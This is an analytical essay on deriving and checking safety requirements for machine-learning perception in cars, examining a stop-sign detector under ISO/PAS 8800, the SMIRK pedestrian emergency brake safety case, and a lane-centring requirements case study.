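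*Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes the framework behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road, which works in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. The paper criticises ISO/PAS 8800 for leaving out the first step of the derivation. The standard assumes that someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the vehicle into error rates for the AI component. ISO 21448 is supposed to cover that conversion but is vague about how to do it.

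In their own method, Werling and colleagues measure the components' performance, calculate the vehicle's risk from it and compare that risk with the limit. In one example, a car brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. Over 1,000 encounters, the sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians respectively. After allowing for the limited data, Werling and colleagues estimate the miss probabilities as 1, 2 and 3 in 1,002. If the sensors fail independently, the probability that at least two miss the same pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. A stop-sign developer could similarly use the miss rate for single frames to calculate the probability of missing a sign, but would need a model of how misses in successive frames depend on each other.

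### One score for three requirements

For the model's developers, Hawkins replaces the three requirements with a single number. The network must reach a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90 in detecting stop signs. Developers calculate mAP as follows:

1. They compare each box the network draws with the labelled box for a sign of the same type. The area the two boxes share, divided by the total area they cover, is their intersection over union (IoU). A detection counts as correct if its IoU reaches a threshold, often 0.5.
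2. They sort the detections by the network's confidence and lower the cut-off step by step, recalculating recall and precision each time. Recall rises as more detections count, while precision usually falls.
3. They calculate the area under the resulting curve, AP = ∫ p(r) dr, where p(r) is the precision at recall r and r runs from 0 to 1. This is the average precision for one type of sign.
4. They take the mean over all types.

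All three requirements affect the score, but a network can reach 0.90 and still fail any one of them. The table shows three hypothetical detectors, scored on stop signs alone with an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Detector | Average precision | Requirement it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the sign in 90% of frames and never reports a false one | 0.90 | Detection in 95% of frames |
| Finds every sign, but one detection in ten is false at every confidence level | 0.90 | False detections: 11% of empty frames if half the test frames are empty, against 1% allowed |
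| Finds every sign with no false detections, but each box only just reaches the overlap threshold | 1.00 | Position within 1.2 metres |

Raising the limit to 0.95 would rule out the first detector, because average precision cannot exceed the highest recall a detector reaches. But it would not guarantee 95% recall on the road, because average precision covers every confidence cut-off and the car uses only one.

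The position error is the largest of the three. Suppose the car estimates distance from the sign's apparent size. A box with the right centre but only 71% of the right width and height has an IoU of 0.5, and it would make a sign 80 metres away seem 113 metres away. Keeping the error below 1.2 metres would take an IoU of about 0.97. If the sign is 15 pixels across, a box one pixel too small in both width and height has an IoU of just 0.87. The car would therefore need another way to find the distance, such as a map or a laser scanner.

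Hawkins recognises that this link needs checking. He tells developers to calculate distances from the video and show that a box with too little overlap also breaks the 1.2-metre limit. But for safety, developers need to show the converse, that every box more than 1.2 metres out fails the overlap test, and the third detector in the table is a counterexample.

Averaging over sign types can also hide a failure to detect stop signs. The requirement covers only stop signs, but if a developer takes the mean over the 43 types in the example's data, a network that is perfect on the other 42 and misses every stop sign scores 0.98. *LFA* (2026), which describes a monitor for object detectors, rejects mAP for labelling a detector's mistakes because this averaging can mask individual missed objects. It instead counts a frame as an error if the detector misses any object in it.

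*Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) already showed that detectors with the same average precision can behave very differently. One of its examples finds only half the objects but makes no false detections. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) compares mAP with a score that gives more weight to objects the car might hit. For YOLOv3, a widely used detector, mAP was higher than the safety score in one test (0.35 against 0.20) and lower in another (0.60 against 0.78), so mAP can err in either direction.

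A single score makes it easy to compare many models. Hawkins uses it to shortlist candidates, then chooses between them by weighing missed signs against false detections. He also warns that developers must understand how the three measures combine. But developers could compare models just as well if each of the three requirements had its own limit, measured at the confidence cut-off the car will use.

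### German images for British roads

Hawkins derives five data requirements from the model requirements and checks them against about 52,000 images of 43 types of sign. The images come from Germany, although the car is meant for the UK.

| Data requirement | What the check found | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Images represent those from the car's own camera | A different camera, with comparable performance and identical resolution | Accept the images |
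| All signs are ones found on UK roads | Some German signs do not apply in the UK | Remove them |
| Each box contains the whole sign, including any hidden part | People draw the boxes and can make mistakes | Train the labellers and check random samples |
| Equal numbers of every sign in the UK's 2016 sign regulations | Too few wildlife warnings, too many speed limits | Merge the wildlife signs into one type and use fewer speed limits |
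| Images cover every viable combination of listed conditions | Too few images with heavy rain | Add synthetic images |

Removing German signs satisfies the second requirement but does not supply the missing British signs. Merging and discarding signs in a German collection cannot meet the fourth requirement, which calls for equal numbers of every sign in the UK regulations.

For stop signs this matters little, because the two countries use almost the same red octagon. Speed-limit signs are more dangerous, because a German 50 looks much like a British 50 but means 50 km/h rather than 50 mph (80 km/h). A network trained in Germany may read the number correctly, but the car will still drive at the wrong speed unless other software accounts for the country. British traffic also keeps to the left, so signs tend to appear on the other side of the image. Hawkins notes that representative images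 should reflect the camera's position on the car, but the reported check covers only performance and resolution.

He does not name the collection, but its size and 43 sign types match the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark. *Man vs. Computer*, by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, describes how they compiled the benchmark's 51,840 images from about ten hours of daytime video. Each image is cropped closely around one sign. Developers could train a network on these images to tell signs apart, but could not use them to measure how often it reports a sign on an empty road, because none of the images shows an empty road.

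The benchmark contains 30 images of each physical sign, taken as the car drove past. Hawkins sets aside 20% of the images for internal testing. If developers picked these at random, image by image, the chance that a given sign would have no image in the test set would be 0.8³⁰, or about one in 800. Almost every sign would appear in both training and testing, and the network could score well by recognising particular signs it had already seen. Stallkamp and colleagues avoided this by keeping all images of a physical sign in the same set.

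### Counting combinations

A second model requirement extends the 0.90 limit to a list of conditions. Rain, fog and glare each have four levels, while ambient light, damage to the sign and how much of the sign is hidden each have three. Under the fifth data requirement, the data must include images of every viable combination of these levels.

Multiplying these out, which Hawkins does not do, gives 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. With 43 types of sign, the data would need 74,304 different kinds of image, but the collection has only about 52,000 images. Some combinations are not viable, since strong glare rarely occurs in thick fog. But even if only a third are viable, there are on average about two images for each, before any are set aside for testing.

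If the data are the public benchmark, they cover far less than that. The benchmark has 51,840 images of 1,728 physical signs, 30 per sign, and the number of signs happens to equal the number of combinations. The weather rarely changes while a car passes a sign, and if all 30 images of each sign share the same conditions, the benchmark covers at most one in 43 of the required kinds of image. It also probably contains little real darkness, since the team filmed only by day.

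The check found that only heavy rain was underrepresented. Counting each condition separately can reveal such a shortage, but it cannot show whether any image combines heavy rain with a damaged sign. Hawkins's remedy is to add synthetic images. Simple mathematical models produce the fog, generative AI produces the rain and glare, and people inspect a random sample of the AI-generated images. This can fill any number of combinations, but the data's adequacy then depends on whether a network responds to synthetic rain as it does to real rain.

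A developer could also require only that every possible trio of conditions be covered. This takes at least 64 combinations instead of 1,728, because the three conditions with four levels each can combine in 64 ways. The trios would include fog, low light and a partly hidden sign together, which Hawkins gives as an example of a case experts considered especially hard. The developer would then have to argue that four or more conditions seldom interact in ways that the trios do not reveal.

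### A haze level of 0.5

Because fog is particularly hard for the car's camera, Hawkins tests the chosen model in artificial haze. The method comes from Paterson, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *DeepCert*. It blends every pixel x of an image with a fog colour C:

x′ = (1 − ε)x + εC

At a haze level of ε = 0 the image is unchanged, at 1 it is blank, and at 0.5 it is an even mix. For each image, the software searches for the haze level at which the network starts to make a mistake, halving the search interval until it is narrower than 0.002. Hawkins reports that the model keeps the required mAP of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

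The requirement lists four fog levels (none, low, medium and high) but gives no haze values for them, so it is unclear whether that result is a pass. If high fog means haze above 0.5, the model fails. Hawkins says he aims to show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but he does not compare it with people. An experiment like the Canadian one could supply a limit based on human performance.

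Engineers can at least translate the haze level into weather. Fog scatters the same fraction of light in every metre, so a distant sign is hazier than a near one. If V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which 5% of a light beam remains, a sign at distance d has a haze level of roughly

ε = 1 − e^(−3d/V)

This equals 0.5 when d is about 0.23 V. The model therefore needs visibility of about 350 metres to reach 0.90 at 80 metres. When visibility is 100 metres, it reaches 0.90 only within 23 metres of the sign. The car could stop comfortably in that distance from about 20 mph, with the same delay and braking as before.

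Developers must report this kind of shortfall upwards. Hawkins describes the process as highly iterative. After a poor result, the team may refine the requirements, change the design, collect more data or renegotiate what the vehicle requires of the network, for example by allowing the system to operate only up to a certain level of fog. Another option would be to limit speed according to visibility.

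However, the haze result is weak support for such a limit. The developers filled gaps in the data with simple mathematical fog, so a test using similar haze may overstate the performance of a network that has learned to handle that formula. Paterson and colleagues note that realistic haze needs more complex models. Hawkins describes the chosen network, "Model 3b", as a detector scored by mAP. The *DeepCert* paper also has a model 3B, but it classifies cropped images of seven speed limits and is scored by accuracy.

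That paper also shows why developers should check accuracy separately for each type of sign. Its two most accurate networks classified a blank image as one particular speed-limit sign. Haze therefore hardly reduced their accuracy on that sign, even when the haze was too thick for them to recognize it.

### Other derivations under the standard

Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, apply the standard to software that decides whether a car is on a road where hands-off driving is allowed. The software could mistake an ordinary road for the motorway beside it and signal that the driver may let go of the wheel. This hazard receives no integrity level under ISO 26262, because the driver remains responsible, but it is still a risk in the ISO 21448 analysis.

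The team, from the chipmaker Qualcomm, starts from a requirement to use diverse sensing to keep the car within its ODD and derives nine specific requirements from it. Each traces to a hazard, a known insufficiency, a measure for use on the road, or a desirable property such as robustness. The numbers in the requirements are less well justified. One requirement is for at least 99% correct classifications and no more than one false classification in ten hours. Another sets the rate at five classifications per second, which gives 180,000 in ten hours, so a 1% error rate would allow 1,800 errors. The two limits can be consistent only if a long run of wrong classifications counts as one.

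Abbaspour and colleagues present the list as a proof of concept and propose correcting its numbers later. Developers would estimate the risk from tests, compare it with a target such as one undesired event per million kilometres, and tighten the requirements if the risk is too high. For example, if the car asks the driver to take over when confidence falls below 0.80, they might raise that threshold to 0.85. This connects the numbers to the overall risk, but only once there is a system to test.

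If a network can't meet its requirements, another option is to give some of them to a different component. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that estimates the charge left in a car's battery. An error could lead to overcharging and, in extreme cases, runaway heating. The paper adds a simple monitor without AI that checks voltage and temperature and blocks dangerous outputs. The network then keeps only the safety requirements for failures that the monitor can't catch. For stop signs, a map could do part of the monitor's job, since it would reveal when the network misses a permanent sign, though not a temporary one at roadworks.

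*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) rates ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive of the standards it compares on machine-learning risks, but finds that even together the standards do not fully cover the limits of neural networks. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about language models in vehicles.

ISO is replacing ISO/PAS 8800 with a full international standard in several parts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, which entered the work programme on 7 October 2026, will contain general requirements for any kind of AI. Later parts will cover machine learning and examples. The responsible working group also began two technical reports in June, both listed by DIN, the German standards body. *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* covers worked applications like the stop-sign detector,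 and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* covers the choice of measurements.

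## A pedestrian emergency brake with a published safety case

The stop-sign detector is a teaching example that is never connected to a real or simulated car. SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake, does brake a car, though only in a driving simulator. Its developers published the code, 185 GB of images and the complete safety case. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* how companies and research organisations in Sweden built it over two years, and they warn that nobody should use it in a real vehicle.

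SMIRK assists a human driver, and its only action is to brake at full force. Its developers kept the ODD as small as they could. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear daylight and with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed.

The safety case follows AMLAS, the method that Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York. It has six stages:

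1. **Scoping:** decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the learned component must meet.
2. **Requirements:** translate these into model requirements and check the translation.
3. **Data:** write data requirements and collect separate data for development, internal testing and verification.
4. **Learning:** train candidate models, test them internally and choose one.
5. **Verification:** have people outside the development team test the chosen model on data the developers have not seen.
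6. **Deployment:** install the model in the system and test the whole.

Each stage ends with a written argument, built from a template, that divides a claim into smaller claims until there is evidence for each. SMIRK's argument draws on 34 documents and data sets. It assumes that the safety requirements allocated to the learned component are the right ones, because AMLAS leaves that question to the safety case for the whole vehicle.

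### From one sentence to ten model requirements

SMIRK must start emergency braking "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. In a hazard analysis, the project partners found two hazards, one for each way SMIRK can violate this requirement. The first is that SMIRK misses a pedestrian, who may die, though the driver can still brake. The second is that SMIRK brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, which the developers call ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver can do nothing about it.

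Two requirements for the learned component follow:

- **Missed pedestrians:** it must identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios once the radar reports an object less than four seconds from collision.
- **Ghost braking:** it must "reject false positive input that does not resemble the training data".

The ghost-braking requirement covers only part of the "only if", because an object can resemble the training data without being a pedestrian, as a scarecrow blown onto the road might. The two requirements can also conflict. If a pedestrian looks unlike anyone in the training data, SMIRK is required both to identify that person and to reject the image.

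The developers then wrote six performance requirements, mostly by adapting earlier work:

| Performance requirement | Source of the number |
|---|---|
| Identify pedestrians within 80 metres with 93% accuracy | An example in AMLAS |
| Miss no more than 7% within 50 metres | Inspired by an earlier study by team members |
| Report no more than 0.1% false positives per image within 80 metres | Inspired by the same study |
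| In 99% of sequences of five images, miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one image | Adapted from Gauerhof and colleagues |
| Place pedestrians within 50 cm of their true position | Gauerhof and colleagues |
| Process at least ten images per second | The developers' judgement that greater speed would hardly shorten the braking distance |

Under four robustness requirements, the component must also perform throughout the ODD and identify pedestrians of any size or appearance, in any upright pose. People sitting or lying on the road are outside its scope.

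There are also 20 data requirements, most of them adapted from the 2020 study of pedestrian crossings. Gauerhof and colleagues had required a "sufficient range" of distances, which is hard to check. Borg and colleagues used a simulator, so they could require every distance from 10 to 100 metres and generate the images. A matrix shows which data requirements support which model requirements, but it doesn't include reasons for the individual links.

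### Numbers that lost their reasons

The 93% is an illustrative figure from AMLAS, not a result of the hazard analysis. Another example in the same guidance uses 80% for pedestrian detection, in a car that takes a majority vote over several images. Borg and colleagues say they confirmed the 93% empirically, first in a feasibility study and then in system tests. But the detector in those system tests found about 99.8% of the pedestrians within 80 metres on the internal test images. Good braking with that detector does not show that 93% would be enough.

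A rough calculation shows how requirements might be derived from the hazard. At 70 km/h the car covers 78 metres in four seconds, so a person standing in the road is 78 metres away when the radar raises the alarm. Braking at 8 m/s², the car needs 24 metres to stop. It can therefore travel for another 54 metres, or 2.8 seconds, before it must brake. At ten images per second, SMIRK could miss the person in about 27 images in a row and the car could still stop in time. But SMIRK bases each decision on a single image, so one false positive can trigger full braking. This situation therefore requires only a loose limit on misses but a very strict one on false positives. If someone steps out just in front of the car, SMIRK can miss them in far fewer images, so the limit on misses would have to depend on how late a pedestrian can appear.

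The developers also reused other numbers whose original reasons don't apply to SMIRK. In the pedestrian-crossing study, the limit of one miss in five frames relied on a component that ignored single-frame changes. SMIRK has no such component, and its camera takes ten images per second instead of 30, so five images cover half a second instead of a sixth. The 50 cm tolerance mattered in a car that used the camera to locate pedestrians. In SMIRK, the radar determines whether an object is on a collision course, and the detector reports only whether it has detected a pedestrian.

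### A second network to reject unfamiliar objects

The simulator offered eight human figures and five plain shapes. The developers divided them so that no figure or shape appeared in more than one data set:

| Data set | Figures | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Man in casual clothes, woman in business-casual clothes, man in business clothes | Cylinder |
| Internal test | Woman in casual clothes, man in business-casual clothes | Sphere, cone |
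| Verification | Woman in business clothes, child, construction worker | Cube, pyramid |

As with the German road signs, this is a stricter test than a random split. The detector is YOLOv5s, a small network that was already widely used. The developers set its confidence threshold to meet the limit of 0.1% false positives per image on the development data.

On the 139,526 internal test images, the detector produced 0.42% false positives per image within 80 metres, four times the limit. This rate makes the detector look better than it is, because about 97% of the images contain a pedestrian. According to the published counts, the detector produced 688 false positives on the 1,000 images from scenes with a cone or a sphere. It usually mistook the shapes for people. With more cones in the test set, the same detector would have had a far higher rate, so a limit per image means little unless the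 requirement also fixes the mix of images. For ghost braking, a more useful measure would be how often the detector is wrong when the radar has found something that is not a pedestrian.

SMIRK therefore has a second network, an autoencoder, which filters out unfamiliar objects. It compresses a picture by about 97% and then tries to reconstruct it. Because it has learned to do this only with the training images, it should reconstruct similar pictures well and others badly. If xᵢ is the original value of pixel i, x′ᵢ the reconstructed value and n the number of pixel values, the error is

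E = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

SMIRK rejects the object if E is above 0.004. The developers first gave the filter the whole camera image, which let it detect nightfall or thick fog but not a cone, because a cone changed too little of the image. The filter worked better when they cropped the image to the detected object and stretched it to the usual proportions of a pedestrian. It still could not reliably distinguish cylinders from people at less than 10 metres, so the developers switched it off at that range. A few simple rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly, provide a further check.

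The filter reduced false positives on the internal test images to 0.012% per image. It rejected every cone and sphere that the detector had mistaken for a person.

### Independent verification and the construction worker

Engineers from Infotiv, a company that had no part in developing the model, then tested it on 208,884 new images.

| Requirement | Limit | Internal test, with filter | Verification, detector alone | Verification, with filter |
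|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | At least 93% | 95.9% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.31% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.012% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses | At most 1% | 0.24% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The percentages in the first row are lower than they should be because the calculation divides by all images, including those with no pedestrian in view. Even a perfect detector would score only about 96%. The largest position error was 12.8 cm, well within the 50 cm limit.

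SMIRK does not meet the requirement on sequences as written, although the verification report concludes that it meets all the requirements. The requirement is that 99% of sequences pass, but the test allowed 3% to fail, and 2.3% did.

The filter caused nearly all of these failures. Within 50 metres it raised the number of misses from 165 to 2,927. According to the published counts, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were images of the construction worker, the only adult man in the verification data, while 203 were of the child and 13 of the woman. Each figure appears in about the same number of images, so SMIRK missed the worker in between 8% and 9% of his images within 50 metres. That is over the 7% limit, although the average over all three figures is under it.

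Borg and colleagues called children the most troublesome group and checked their results separately, finding that SMIRK missed only 0.81% of them within 50 metres. They do not discuss the worker or include him in their log of known weaknesses. The log does include pedestrians at the edge of the picture, whom SMIRK missed in 22% of images.

The filter followed the ghost-braking requirement when it rejected the worker, who evidently did not look enough like the three people in the training data. But this violated the robustness requirement to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance. The data requirements did not prevent the problem. They require images of every type of pedestrian in the ODD, and the eight figures together cover every type, but the developers trained both networks on only three of them. Training on the worker as well would probably solve the problem for him, but people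 on real roads wear many more kinds of clothing than the figures in the simulator.

Wrong rejections also do more harm than ordinary misses. If the detector misses someone in one image, it can try again a tenth of a second later. But once the filter rejects an object, SMIRK treats it as unfamiliar for the rest of the encounter. The developers accept this because the human driver remains in control and can brake, but a driverless car would have nobody to do so.

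### Wrong box, right decision

A false positive in the image tests does not always mean ghost braking. The tests count a detection as correct only if its IoU (overlap with the labelled box) is at least 0.5. In one of the paper's examples, the network detects a visible part of a pedestrian, but the labelled box is much larger, probably because of a single pixel below the arm. The IoU is 0.3, so the test records a false positive, although braking would be correct if that person were on a collision course.

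After filtering, none of the false positives in the verification data involved a shape. Most were distant children with inaccurate boxes, and 507 of the 512 false positives involving children were more than 80 metres away, beyond the range of the requirements. Borg and colleagues therefore use "false positive" only for the detector's errors and "ghost braking" for the car's. They report that newcomers to the field struggled to see how a detected pedestrian could count as a false positive.

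The reverse also happened in the system tests. The developers ran the complete system through 38 simulated scenarios, 25 with a pedestrian and 13 with a shape. In all 25 pedestrian scenarios, SMIRK recognised the person in the first possible image and started to brake, but it avoided a collision in only 23.

In one of the two collisions, the pedestrian started only 15 metres from the car, and braking reduced the car's speed from 11 m/s to about 3 m/s. In the other, a woman 20 metres away ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s, and the car hit her at 15.99 m/s. If it had braked at 8 m/s² from the start, it would have slowed to between 3 and 4 m/s before reaching her. Either the radar reported her late or the brakes took effect late, and the paper doesn't say which. None of the six performance requirements limits either delay, since the one on speed covers only image processing.

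Both collisions count as passes, because the top requirement is to start braking, not to avoid or soften the impact. The developers justify the requirement by saying that the car should stop if it can and otherwise slow down to reduce the harm. In the woman's case, SMIRK met the requirement but did almost nothing to prevent or reduce the harm.

The choice of scenarios also left gaps. Figure, distance, starting side, walking speed, direction and car speed can be combined in 2,430 ways. The developers used software to select 25 combinations meant to include every pair of values at least once. However, six figures and five directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario covers only one of these, so 25 scenarios cannot include them all. Only one scenario has a pedestrian moving straight towards the car, and in that one the car hit the woman at almost full speed.

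SMIRK braked for none of the shapes. The developers then repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical settings and reported that every repeat passed. Together, the two rounds included 26 runs with shapes and no ghost braking. Even if the runs were independent, this would show only with 95% confidence that SMIRK brakes for fewer than about 11% of such objects.

The construction worker appeared in four scenarios, for a total of eight runs including repeats, and SMIRK braked for him each time. If the filter rejected him at random in 8% or 9% of images, eight successes in a row would still happen about half the time. Eight runs are too few to show that the rejections do not matter on the road.

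### The developers' defence, and AMLAS since then

Borg and colleagues chose a minimal ODD so that they could present a complete safety case, which still fills dozens of pages. They also argue that publishing everything lets others check their reasoning. This is a strong defence, since the results for the construction worker come from their own tables.

The developers acknowledge that the simulator limits the evidence. Its scenes contain only scripted objects, so the filter has been tested on only five plain shapes and no animals, bins or fallen branches. All the pedestrians share one radar signature and all the shapes share another, which may make them easier to tell apart than real objects. The developers believe that the requirements would carry over to real vehicles and that the work on data and deployment would change most. But the conflict between rejecting unfamiliar objects and recognising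 unfamiliar people would probably get worse, because real roads contain more of both. The safety case also excludes deliberate attacks, because ISO 21448 does.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) cites SMIRK as independent evidence that developers can apply AMLAS. This journal version of AMLAS keeps the six stages but replaces the scattered examples in the 2021 version with a single one, the stop-sign detector that Hawkins also used for ISO/PAS 8800. It states the requirement on false detections more clearly, as a probability of less than 1% per frame.

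The deployment stage changed most. In 2021 it centred on a log of the errors that developers expected from the model. Paterson and colleagues instead ask developers to record their assumptions about the hardware, software and inputs, check them on the installed system, and keep monitoring them in use. For example, if the computer in a car needs a compressed version of the network that stores its weights less precisely, the developers should repeat the verification tests on that computer.

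Monitoring can also reveal that the requirements are incomplete. When a hospital used AI software to help diagnose prostate cancer, the software's developers discovered that it could correctly report cancer but mark too little of the affected tissue, a hazard their original analysis had missed. For SMIRK, the corresponding assumption would be that pedestrians look enough like the three figures in the training data. Developers could monitor this assumption by recording every object that the detector classifies as a pedestrian but the filter rejects, and having people check the images. The verification data already contained more than 2,500 such images of one construction worker.

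## Lane centring, from failures per hour to recall and precision

SMIRK's developers took their 93% from an example in AMLAS. The University of York group behind AMLAS has since tried to calculate such figures from the hazard itself. *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) starts with a permitted rate of dangerous failures and ends with recall and precision requirements for a neural network, with a written justification for each step.

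The imaginary car is 1.8 metres wide and drives at a constant 31 m/s (about 70 mph) in a 3.7-metre lane on an American motorway. A network finds the lane markings in each camera image, a tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the centre of the lane, and a controller steers.

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | The car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
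| Perception | The car's estimated sideways position is never wrong by more than 0.66 m for longer than 143 frames in a row; the permitted probability of violating this is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
| Perception | The tracker does not extrapolate from old detections for more than 0.94 seconds |
| Model | Accuracy is at least 0.889 |
| Model | Recall is above 0.910 and precision above 0.995 |
| Model | The mean squared error of correct detections is below 0.66 m |

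Four requirements for the lane detector as a component sit between the perception level and the model level. They limit position errors, false detections, missed markings and runs of consecutive frames without a detection. These runs must be shorter than 94 frames, which matches 0.94 seconds if the camera takes 100 frames per second. The requirements depend on the frame rate, but the paper doesn't state it. For example, 143 frames last 1.43 seconds at 100 frames per second and 4.8 seconds at 30.

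A centred car has 0.95 m to spare on each side, so an error of 0.66 m leaves 0.29 m. But the requirement allows an error of any size for up to 1.43 seconds. In that time, a sideways acceleration of 0.93 m/s² moves a car 0.95 m, and the case study allows accelerations of up to 3 m/s². Unless the tracker or controller damps sudden changes, the car could reach the line without violating the requirement.

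### A budget from disengagement reports

The York paper cites *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) for its risk budgets. That paper proposes at most 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a thousandth of its figure for human drivers. York's limit is ten times looser, but it applies to leaving the safe area, which may not kill anyone. The two limits would agree if one departure in ten were fatal, though the York paper does not make this argument.

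Shahbeigi and colleagues divided the budget among components using data from *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving* (Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues, 2023). The data count disengagements, when a test driver or the system itself switched off automated driving, on Californian roads between December 2020 and November 2021. Perception caused 1,229 of the 2,629 disengagements, and lane detection alone caused 157. The York paper doesn't show its calculation, but its figures of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ for perception and 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the lane detector match these shares of 10⁻⁸.

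This method gives the largest allowance to whatever fails most often, regardless of how dangerous its failures are. The data also fit the case poorly, because the rates that Richter and colleagues calculated imply an average speed of about 20 km/h, which suggests city streets rather than motorways. In those cars, lane detection led to a disengagement about once in 2,100 hours, while York's budget allows one failure in 1.7 billion hours. Many of the disengagements would not have ended in a crash, but nobody has estimated how many.

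Testing the lane detector directly against its budget of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ failures per hour would take about five billion failure-free hours, so its safety argument has to rest on the derivation. By contrast, *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025), which derives requirements for a network that recognises signs for taxiing aircraft, starts from a limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per taxi operation, which about 15,000 failure-free operations would support.

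### A sentence template for a component that makes mistakes

Engineers often write requirements to a template, so that each one states its conditions and the required response. In a common template called EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), a requirement might read, "When lane markings are visible, the lane detector shall output their positions to the tracker." A detector whose positions are two metres off would still satisfy this requirement. Another template, FRET, is more formal, but its designers meant it for deterministic components. Shahbeigi and colleagues extended it with fields for error rates and sequences of inputs.

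The example below uses values from the case study, with an invented context, condition and confidence.

| Field | What it specifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The part of the ODD where the requirement applies | Dry motorway in daylight |
| Condition | When it applies | Both lane markings are in view |
| Metric | What to measure | Error in sideways position |
| Relation and acceptance criterion | The threshold | No more than 0.66 m |
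| Number of inputs | The frames over which to judge it | Not exceeded for more than 143 consecutive frames |
| Probability of failure | How often the car may violate it | Below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour |
| Confidence | How certain the claim must be | 95% |

The number of inputs is the most useful addition, because it distinguishes an isolated miss from a run of misses. Confidence is the least settled addition. The paper describes it both as uncertainty about the requirement and as the share of time the condition must hold, such as 90%, and leaves the details for later. The second meaning would defeat the purpose of a limit of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, since the car could ignore the requirement a tenth of the time.

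### Checking the arithmetic

The bound on undetected frames is the easiest to reproduce. According to the paper, the network may report no marking in at most 79.8% of frames, counting both frames where it missed a marking and frames where there was none. If frames are independent, the probability of 94 such frames in a row is 0.798⁹⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, which matches the lane detector's budget. But the car moves only 31 cm between frames, so if the network misses a worn marking in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next.

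The calculation also changes the units, applying a budget of 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour to a single run of frames. At 100 frames per second, a run could start at any of 360,000 frames in an hour. Even if frames were independent, runs of 94 would occur about 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ times per hour, some 74,000 times the budget. Correcting this lowers the limit only from 79.8% to about 70.5%, because raising a number to the power 94 magnifies small differences. This sensitivity also makes the independence assumption risky.

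In setting the accuracy requirement, Shahbeigi and colleagues try to allow for errors that persist. They assume that the failure probability starts at P and grows by 5% with each frame, and that the cumulative probability over 143 frames must stay below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰. They conclude that P must be below 0.027, which means an accuracy of at least 0.973.

On the simplest reading of that model, the probability after 143 steps is P × 1.05¹⁴³, or about 1,070P, and P would have to be below 6 × 10⁻¹³. The printed value does follow from multiplying 143 probabilities, each 1.05 times the last:

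P¹⁴³ × 1.05^(0 + 1 + … + 142) = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so P ≈ 0.027

However, the "probabilities" in this product exceed 1 from frame 76 and reach about 28 by the last frame. Capping them at 1 would relax the limit on P to about 0.24. If the paper's limit of 0.027 comes from the uncapped product, it is stricter than the model requires with valid probabilities.

The paper then lowers the required accuracy from 0.973 to 0.889, citing "architectural mitigations and offline validation results". That permits errors in 11.1% of frames instead of 2.7%. A good tracker might well justify the difference, but the paper does not describe the mitigations or give the results, so readers cannot trace 0.889 back to the hazard.

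The limits on recall and precision again use the stricter figure of 0.027 for misses and false detections together. If a share m of frames contains a marking, a network that only just meets both limits misses markings in 0.09m of all frames and reports false ones in about 0.005m, a total of roughly 0.095m. This total stays within 0.027 only if fewer than 29% of frames contain a marking. On a marked motorway, nearly all frames should contain one, so the network would be wrong in about 9.4% of frames. The two limits also guarantee an accuracy of about 0.906, so the separate requirement of 0.889 is redundant.

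None of the model requirements specifies a number of inputs, although the template has a field for it. A network that loses the lane for 1.5 seconds in every 17 can still have a recall of 0.912 and perfect precision. During each gap, the tracker would have to extrapolate for over half a second longer than allowed. Precision counts all false detections equally, although according to the paper, a marking reported too close to the car is more dangerous than one reported too far away.

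The position requirement has a similar weakness. It limits a squared error to 0.66 metres, although squared errors are measured in square metres. If the intended limit is 0.66 m², the network could place both markings 80 cm too far to the left in every frame and pass with 0.64 m². The estimated lane centre would also be 80 cm off, and a car that followed it would drive 15 cm from the line. If the network placed each marking 80 cm too far outwards instead, the score would be the same but the centre would be correct. Averaging over a whole test set can also hide single errors, since nine perfect detections and one that is 2.5 metres out would still pass.

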